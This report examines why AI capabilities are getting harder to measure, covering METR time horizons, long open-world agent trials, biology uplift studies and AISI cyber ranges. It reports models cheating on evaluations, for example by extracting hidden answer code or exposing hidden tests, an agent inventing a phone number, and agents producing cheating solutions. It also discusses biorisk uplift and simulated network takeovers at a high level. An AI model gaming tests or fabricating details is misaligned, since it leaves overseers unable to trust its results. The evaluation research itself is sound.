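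Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR's estimates become very uncertain once a model can do the hardest tasks, because the suite has no harder tasks to set an upper limit. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added that model to its page in May 2026, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

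More long tasks would help, but measuring how long people take to complete them is expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000. In the original study, only about half of the human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR uses only the successful ones. If that rate held and the failed attempts took as long, each usable measurement would cost about $16,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for several weeks to take part.

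Another weakness is that models can cheat on the tests. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate versions of its work that contained code to reveal the hidden tests.

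The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs. R&D World gives the three results:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that leaving out the cheating discards data from some of the most informative tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. The usual rule measures how often the model did the task as instructed. But a run that ends in cheating can't show whether the model could have finished honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate the model's ability.

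These problems affect more than one developer, because METR has published horizons for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and several Chinese companies, all on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues warn that the errors are highly correlated between models, since a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. This is a reason to trust the trend more than any individual estimate, but a fault in the suite would also mislead people about several companies' models in the same direction.

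METR has since changed its approach. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, using five difficult tasks over ten business days. One task was a low-budget version of a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

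In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

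Longer tasks should raise the highest level of ability the suite can measure. The open-ended ones also test whether a model can decide which problem is worth working on, which none of the programming tasks in the old suite required. But they again need human graders, whose time is expensive and who may disagree.

### What the curve says about reliability

A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours fails about half the tasks that take a person two working days, and few people would hand over that much work with that chance of failure. The model can be trusted only with shorter tasks, and how much shorter depends on the horizon and on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

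The simplest assumption is a constant failure rate, where each additional hour of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. If an agent has a 50% chance of working for 16 hours without one, it has a 25% chance of working for 32. The chance of success at length t is then e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. The 50% horizon is ln 2 ÷ λ, or 0.693 ÷ λ, and the 80% horizon is ln 1.25 ÷ λ, or 0.223 ÷ λ. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, whatever the failure rate, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours.

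Mineault and colleagues compared this prediction with METR's published results. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, as expected with a constant failure rate, but about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of only 3.2 hours. The researchers estimate that the ratio for METR's human testers was 0.04.

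For the same 50% horizon, the lower ratio they call an improvement means more reliability on long tasks but less on short ones. Mineault and colleagues describe the curves with a formula from survival analysis, the Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k to the constant-rate model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the work goes on. The table below applies the formula to three hypothetical workers, each with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

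| Type of curve | k | 80% horizon | Success at 1 hour | Success at 40 hours | Success at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 1 | 5.2 hours | 96% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Ratio of 0.2, as in models since GPT-4 | 0.70 | 3.2 hours | 91% | 27% | 3% |
| Ratio of 0.04, as in the human testers | 0.35 | 38 minutes | 77% | 38% | 21% |

If the curves held for tasks that take a month of work (160 hours), a worker with the human curve would succeed about seven times as often as one with the recent models' curve. This extrapolation is very uncertain, because the longest tasks in METR's suite before November took about 30 hours.

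Mineault and colleagues attribute the human advantage largely to metacognition. People notice when an approach is failing and change it, so an early mistake need not ruin the project. They suspect that the additional training developers have done since GPT-4 has given models some of this ability. But the ratio has stayed near 0.2 while the 50% horizon has risen about 240-fold, from four minutes to 16 hours. In their view, newer models make fewer mistakes at each step but are no better at recovering from them.

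The ratio doesn't establish this. METR records whether each run succeeds, and the curve combines results from many different tasks, so a change in its shape may come from the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent never recovers from a mistake and fails at a constant rate throughout each task, but half the tasks are easy for it and half are hard. Its chance of success halves with every 40 hours of task length on the easy ones and with every hour on the hard ones. Over the whole set, its 50% horizon is 3.9 hours and its 80% horizon is about 43 minutes. The ratio is 0.18, almost the same as for recent models, even though this agent cannot recover from mistakes.

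Something like this seems to happen in practice, since GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks of similar length and always failed on another third. The human figure has the same problem, because the testers also differ in skill. It also comes from only two points on a curve, a 50% success rate at 90 minutes and a 20% rate at 16 hours. Researchers would have to read the records of the runs to find out whether models recover from mistakes, as Kwa and colleagues did for 63 failed runs. Repeating a failed action accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures but only two of the 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. This is some evidence that recovery has improved, although o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4.

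The ratio is still a useful warning for a company that needs a model to succeed four times out of five. On tasks like METR's, it should treat a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% reliability as a three-hour model. The data are little help for stricter requirements. At 99% reliability, the same model's horizon would be about 14 minutes if the failure rate were constant and about two minutes on the curve for recent models. METR says that measuring the 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

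### Benchmark hours and working hours

METR designed its main suite to have clear instructions and automatic grading. Real work is often messier. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Even the October rates were below 50%, although METR had estimated that spring that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on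 METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

Part of this gap may arise because the estimates count different people's hours. METR's testers start each task knowing nothing about the project, as a freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on a small set of repairs to METR's own software, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models performed as the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio held more widely, an insider would need roughly one to three hours for work that takes a newcomer 16. That is close to OpenAI's figure if OpenAI had its own experienced researchers in mind.

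Naam says the gap keeps growing, however, which a fixed conversion can't explain. He finds that from June to October, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. But the length of task that agents could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled between March and October, when they did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Agents may have become able to sometimes complete much longer tasks without becoming reliable at them. The mix of tasks may also have changed, and the success rates are OpenAI's own estimates.

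A single time horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

### Trials that last for days

Some researchers now study one or a few long tasks in depth instead of trying to build large sets of them. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call these studies open-world evaluations. An agent works on a long, real task, and people may help it past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested. Researchers judge the result mainly by reading the record of the run.

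The CRUX project began by asking an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers chose the task for its paperwork, since the agent had to handle security certificates, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and wait for a review. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and had its own virtual Mac, an email account and an Apple developer account.

The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, handed these checks to helper agents and shortened its daily notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

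People intervened five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth time, the agent asked for help because it had lost track of login details the researchers had given it. The record also shows that the agent made up a telephone number for Apple's form, which a pass mark would have hidden. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they think this may have encouraged it to invent the number. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store screenshots had visible formatting errors.

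The experiment is good evidence that an agent can get through an unfamiliar bureaucratic process with little help. It is weaker evidence about long tasks, because the agent spent most of the ten days waiting. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the agent never had to revise its app in response to criticism.

Anthropic's C compiler project is a better test of sustained work. A compiler translates a program into instructions a computer can run. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write one from scratch over two weeks, for about $20,000. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it passed 99% of a demanding set of standard tests and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from the standard GCC compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off.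 Once the code reached around 100,000 lines, fixing one bug broke something else. The first problem a user reported on the project's public page was that "Hello world", the simplest program beginners write, did not compile.

MirrorCode, from Epoch AI, asks agents to reimplement large existing programs. It presents its preliminary results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks. Copying an existing program, like writing a compiler, has an unusually clear goal, because the copy's behaviour can be checked against the original's. Success on such tasks shows that agents can keep a large project coherent, but does not show whether they could decide what the project should be.

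Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten other trials, including Carlini's. The table compares four of them with their own.

| Trial | Duration | Approximate cost | Human role | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone app (CRUX) | 10 days | $1,000 | removed obstacles | invented a phone number |
| C compiler | 2 weeks | $20,000 | monitored the agents | bug fixes broke working features |
| Web browser | 1 week | $10,000–50,000 | set-up only | far from production quality |
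| Copy of Next.js, a tool for building websites | 1 week | $1,100 | worked with the agent | existing software did much of the work |
| Design tool | 25 hours | $200 | set-up only | no independent check |

These trials can't rank models. They differ in task, budget and software, and most were run only once, so luck could easily outweigh any difference between two agents. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds only one time in ten might do so on its first attempt, and a team may be more inclined to write up that attempt than a failure. For many trials, the only account comes from the people who ran them, some of whom work for the company that made the model.

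Human help makes the results even harder to interpret. In one of the trials, researchers asked two coding agents to train a language model to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and produced solutions that cheated, but one succeeded with human guidance. The guidance contributed to that success, but nobody can tell how much without a detailed record of each intervention. Even with records, a reader may miss important behaviour, because they can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

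Kapoor and colleagues accept most of these limits because they want to know what an agent can do under favourable conditions, before many people can do the same. One well-documented success shows that something is possible. This may be the more useful fact for a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, since a determined attacker can try many times. A failed trial is less informative, because a larger budget or a little more help might have changed the result.

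## Can a written test capture hands-on skill?

An AI agent can write a compiler or publish an app entirely on a computer, but laboratory biology requires a person at the bench. Developers therefore want to know whether an AI model could coach someone with little training through the work. Nearly all the tests they use for this are written, yet much of what an experienced biologist knows is hard to put in writing.

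### Two kinds of tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, because newcomers learn it by working beside someone experienced and failing many times. Instructions may tell them to handle a sample gently, but how gently depends on the material and the equipment. Olvera also cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with about $1 billion and its own doctors and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. Olvera attributes the failure to its specialists' lack of experience with the particular steps.

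Some of this knowledge is bodily, such as a steady hand or a feel for a particular machine, and researchers call it somatic tacit knowledge. A language model has no hands, so what matters is whether its advice can help a novice acquire the skill, which exam questions can't measure.

Other tacit knowledge concerns troubleshooting. An experienced virologist may recognise why an experiment failed even though no textbook describes the fault. A written test can capture this kind of knowledge because virologists can explain it when asked. The line between the two kinds isn't sharp. Judging whether cells look healthy takes a practised eye, for example, but a test question can include a photograph. Revill and Jefferson (2023) call tacit knowledge a "somewhat slippery concept" and argue that information technology has already eroded parts of it.

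### What developers tested in 2025

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Epoch AI, June 2025), Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests that eight developers had described in their latest model documents. For three of the developers, they counted how many tests were benchmarks in the narrow sense of fixed questions that a program can grade.

| Developer and models | Biology tests | Question-and-answer benchmarks | Share |
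|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4) | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| OpenAI (o3 and o4-mini) | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 5 | 4 | 80% |

Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for such risks but gave almost no details. Ho and Berg found no published biology results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

The three most common benchmarks were the Virology Capabilities Test, parts of LAB-Bench, and WMDP. Models had already saturated the last two, and Ho and Berg doubted that those two revealed much about danger. Many WMDP questions reminded them of a science quiz. The protocol questions in LAB-Bench ask a model to find an error that the test's designers inserted into published instructions, but someone in a real laboratory could look up the correct version.

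The remaining tests were mostly red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model, and trials in which people wrote plans with or without AI. Developers described these so briefly that outsiders could hardly interpret them. For instance, Anthropic set one warning level at five times the score of people who had only the internet. That group scored 25%, so the warning level would be 125%, and Anthropic didn't state in its document whether the scale went beyond 100%.

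None of these tests measured hands-on skill, and Ho and Berg found that they barely covered, if at all, access to a laboratory, which is expensive to set up and hard to acquire unnoticed. They thought both gaps were real but easy to exaggerate, because expert virologists do not single out hands-on skill as the main obstacle and many people already have access to a laboratory. They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. Anthropic had added safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out that risk, and Ho and Berg largely supported the decision.

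### What newer tests have added

Developers now report more, but most of the additions are still written. xAI now publishes biology results, and OpenAI links its tests to particular thresholds, unlike in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic reported trials in which biologists with doctorates planned work with and without AI. Those with AI did better, but even the best plan was not fully workable. Reflection AI, a new American developer, has adopted the same virology test as its older rivals. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives its results for the text-only questions, on which experts average 21.1%, and for a separate test on human pathogens.

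Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 come closer to testing everyday laboratory judgement. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model must interpret raw results, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. Older benchmarks tend to use tidy figures that scientists selected for publication.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, tests agents on 20 decisions taken from the records of real laboratories. The agent sees what the scientists knew at the time and has to choose the next experiment. Graders compare its choice with the laboratory's decision, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they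 had the relevant knowledge. Each agent tried each task only once. A low score may partly reflect reasonable disagreement, because the laboratory's decision was not necessarily the best one.

### How the Virology Capabilities Test reaches for tacit knowledge

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent biological catastrophes, designed the Virology Capabilities Test to cover the troubleshooting that virologists learn at the bench. The answers are not supposed to be available online. Ho and Berg consider the test much more informative about real danger than LAB-Bench or WMDP. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, even with internet access.

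That figure is low partly because the test gives no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose a question has five statements, and an expert has a 74% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. The expert will get all five right, and earn the point, only 22% of the time (0.74⁵ = 0.22). Someone who is right about 85% of the statements will earn the point 44% of the time, so a modest difference in knowledge can double the score.

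OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test, the best result at the time of Ho and Berg's review. According to METR (2026), it outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic called the test saturated because Claude Opus 4 had passed the expert average, but Ho and Berg think this was a mistake because the best model still missed more than half the points.

The result is good evidence that models know some of what virologists learn by practice. But the specialists who wrote the questions had already noticed what matters in each problem and described it in the right terms. A novice would have to do that alone, and might not realise when the model's answer was wrong.

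### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices directly in an uplift trial, which compares people who have AI help with people who do not. Earlier hands-on studies of this kind were rare, and most were short or had ten participants or fewer.

The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, then randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, were current in the summer of 2025, and had their safety filters switched off. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions.

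The team chose five tasks to represent the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was success at all three core tasks. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

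| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

On the trial's main measure, four people in the AI group succeeded, compared with five in the other group. If two more people with AI had succeeded, the AI group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the null result does not show that AI had no effect.

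The team also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but it makes a very large effect unlikely. The AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. These results suggest modest help, but the estimate is less secure than the planned comparison because the team chose the model after seeing the results.

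The participants' habits fit the view that written advice conveys hands-on skill poorly. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. People who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells, and over the course of the study the AI group became less confident that AI was useful. But many of them did not use it fully, since 40% never uploaded an image.

### What the result shows about later models

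The results suggest that manual skill was not the main barrier for novices. Without AI, 55% managed to grow cells, a task experts had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Far fewer succeeded at assembling DNA, although part of that task is done entirely on a computer.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the reason in participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with AI. To assemble the DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection and a suitable method for joining them. The original analysis credited 56 of the 77 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

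So 41% of the people who reached the hands-on stage with a workable plan succeeded, compared with the 21% that the original count implied. If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the hands-on work. Still, bad advice clearly caused many of the failures. Hands-on skill mattered too, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan did not succeed.

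Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found and handle badly worded questions better. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to how much current models can help a novice. But these improvements don't show that the newer models would help more, since giving better advice in a replayed conversation is different from getting a person through the experiment. In November 2026 the team still described a trial with more advanced models as future work, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

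Evidence from tasks done entirely on a computer points to a larger effect than the laboratory estimate of 1.4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. However, this figure measures accuracy, while the laboratory estimate measures completed tasks. The review also cites two earlier studies of planning on paper, by OpenAI and RAND, that found no significant benefit from older models.

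### Whether written tests are worth running

Olvera thinks most biology tests may measure the wrong thing. If the hard part is physical work, a test of written knowledge will misjudge how much AI helps. It also won't detect it if AI tools begin to supply the hands-on skill people lack, for example by watching them work over video and correcting them. Olvera says the Virology Capabilities Test goes far beyond textbooks but doubts that anyone yet knows whether it predicts real capability.

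Others dispute how high the barrier is. One reader of Olvera's essay, who had worked with DNA, replied that most steps need only basic coordination and knowledge of the equipment, and that Aum Shinrikyo was unusually incompetent. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written on behalf of a group of SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, similarly argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. The trial partly supports both sides. More than half the novices learned cell culture from the internet alone, but about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks.

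SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that a good trial is stronger evidence than a written test. It ranks four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest:

1. theoretical arguments
2. tests of the model alone
3. trials with people in real laboratories
4. actual attacks or near misses involving AI

On this view, written tests are worth running because they are much better than theory, and developers can repeat them for every new model. A poor score can also be reassuring if the testers made a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance through prompting, tools and training. SecureBio has an interest in this argument because it created the most prominent virology test, but its post also discusses the weaknesses of such tests at length.

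SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a large enough trial costs millions. METR's figures only partly support this. Its post, by a researcher who helped run the trial, puts the trial at $1.9 million, the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million, so the trial cost less than LAB-Bench, one of the standard benchmarks. Benchmarks save money mainly through reuse, because running an existing one on a new model costs a fraction of what it cost to build. METR adds that most benchmarks soon become too easy for new models, which reduces that saving.

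Time is the harder constraint, because the trial took four people more than a year and a developer usually has only a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were at work. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year and using written tests in between. This would work for a model that the developer can restrict later, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

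SecureBio wants to find which test scores predict success in the laboratory, so that developers could use those tests as a cheap substitute for a trial. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is a start, since it identifies a specific piece of advice that a written test could check. But one trial, in which AI had little measurable effect, provides very little data for calibrating the tests. Researchers would need several trials, with models that differ in how much they help.

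### Which way the omissions push a risk estimate

Suppose someone estimates the danger from novices directly from a model's test scores. The gaps would distort that estimate in different directions.

| What the written tests leave out | Likely effect on the estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily skill | too high | a sound plan can fail at the bench |
| Access to a laboratory | too high for people without access | the model's knowledge does not provide equipment |
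| Asking good questions and noticing bad answers | too high | specialists write the test questions |
| Help over many weeks | too low | a person can report a failure and try again |

Forecasts made before the trial suggest that the overestimates were larger in 2025. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups and wrongly predicted a large advantage for AI. METR says several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates moved closer together once they had seen the trial and one another's predictions. The forecasters also said that a fivefold effect in a future trial would correspond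 to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

A trial also leaves things out. This one supplied a laboratory and most of the materials and let people attempt the tasks separately, so it probably made the whole job look easier than it is. It also lasted only eight weeks and relied on people who were new to both biology and this use of AI, whereas a determined person could take longer and learn to use the models better. Other people may also build tools that make the models more useful.

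The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have training. They can work at the bench, may have access to a laboratory, and are better able to notice when a model is wrong. The first three gaps in the table therefore matter less for them, and a high written score may be a more accurate sign of how much a model could help them. METR warns that trials with experts would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established task.

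## What is missed when skills are tested one at a time?

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 69% of the novices with AI succeeded at growing cells, 16% at assembling DNA and 18% at producing the virus. If success at each task were independent of success at the others, about 2% would have completed all three (the product of these rates), but 5.2% did. In the group with only the internet, the expected share was 1.2% and the actual share was 6.6%. Across both groups, nine people completed all three tasks, compared with an expected two or three, probably because people who are good at one laboratory task tend to be good at the others.

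Nobody could have worked out the combined result from the three separate rates. Most AI benchmarks have the same problem because they test one skill at a time, while a research project or an attack on a company's network requires many skills used in the right order.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose a project has n steps, and a model has the same chance p of succeeding at each one, regardless of how the earlier steps went. If it gets one try at each step and any failure ends the project, its chance of finishing is pⁿ. The second column of the table applies this to a 32-step project, and the other two columns relax the assumptions.

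| Success at each step | Chance of finishing | With one retry per step | If steps may depend on one another (no retries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 0% to 90% |
| 97% | 38% | 97% | 4% to 97% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | 68% to 99% |

Under the original assumptions, a model that improves from 90% to 99% per step scores only a tenth higher on a single-skill test but becomes 21 times as likely to finish the chain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) analyses the same effect in terms of chain length. By this arithmetic, a model has an even chance of finishing a chain of about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. The gain from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a benchmark, but it lets the model finish chains ten times as long at the same odds.

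The retry column is calculated for a model that notices every failure and gets one more independent try. If its accuracy is 90%, it fails a step only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time, so it does as well as a model with 99% accuracy and no retries. Noticing and repairing mistakes can therefore matter as much as skill, and a test that allows only one attempt doesn't measure that ability.

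The last column does not assume that the steps are independent. If all the failures fall in the same few runs, every other run succeeds, and the chance of finishing can be as high as p. If no two failures fall in the same run, each one spoils a different run, and the chance drops to 1 − 32 × (1 − p), or to zero if that is negative. A model with a 97% success rate at every step could therefore finish anywhere from 4% to 97% of its runs. An average over the steps is even less informative, because a model that always succeeds at 31 steps and always fails at the other one also averages 97% but never finishes.

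All of these figures are based on the assumption that a step is as hard within the project as on its own. In a project, the model usually also has to work out what the next step is and start from whatever its earlier steps left behind, which a benchmark task typically doesn't require.

METR's results fit a constant failure rate throughout a task well. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) took this as a sign that longer tasks consist of more subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. He has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). Curves that combine different tasks can't show whether it does, but the paper argues that repeated runs of the same task can.

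### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run several models repeatedly through one long cyberattack. It built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated network of about 20 machines that models can attack safely. The attack has 32 steps, from a first survey of a company's network to a full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

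AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results from April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The difference between three and six could be due to chance, since there were only ten attempts each.

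These results allow a rough check of the multiplication model. If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the run, Opus 4.6's average would imply a success rate of about 95% per step and about two finished runs out of ten. Mythos Preview should have finished four or five in April. Both finished slightly fewer, perhaps because a few steps are much harder than the rest and runs tend to get stuck there, but the shortfalls are small enough to be chance.

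Another, more basic problem with the model is that a run didn't end at the first failure. The AI systems could keep trying until they had used 100 million tokens, and they got further the more they used. The range therefore measures persistence and recovery as well as skill.

The same models compare differently on AISI's separate tasks, which are mostly capture-the-flag challenges at four levels of difficulty. On the second-easiest level, Mythos Preview solved over 85% of the tasks, a result that UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* describes as broadly comparable to Opus 4.6's. On the expert level, it solved 73%.

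The six longest tasks, each about a day's work for an expert, were even less useful for distinguishing the newest models. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth once AISI lifted a strict token limit. Even so, GPT-5.5 failed to finish the range in seven of its ten attempts.

Multiplying success rates on individual tasks doesn't predict the score on a full attack either. A model that succeeded at 73% of steps would finish a 32-step chain about once in 24,000 attempts, but Mythos Preview finished three times in ten. It could retry, and most of the steps were presumably much easier than an expert challenge, since they would take a person under 40 minutes on average. To predict the result, a developer would need success rates for the steps of that attack, which a general collection of tasks doesn't provide.

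Separate tasks can also make a model look closer to its rivals than it is. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on separate tasks at every level of difficulty, which put it four months behind. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5, which put it almost seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, matched Opus 4.5 on the tasks but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

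Ranges also miss things. When a model stalls, its progress chart can't show whether it lacked one skill or lost track of the whole plan, and the later steps go untested. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack the equipment. The later checkpoint finished the range in three of ten attempts.

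### Ranges with no planted route

Both ranges were soft targets. They had no active defenders, a model lost nothing by setting off alarms, and the designers had planted the weaknesses it needed. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on a range with stronger security and no planted route. AISI told the models to take administrative control of a fictional company's research network and left them to work out how.

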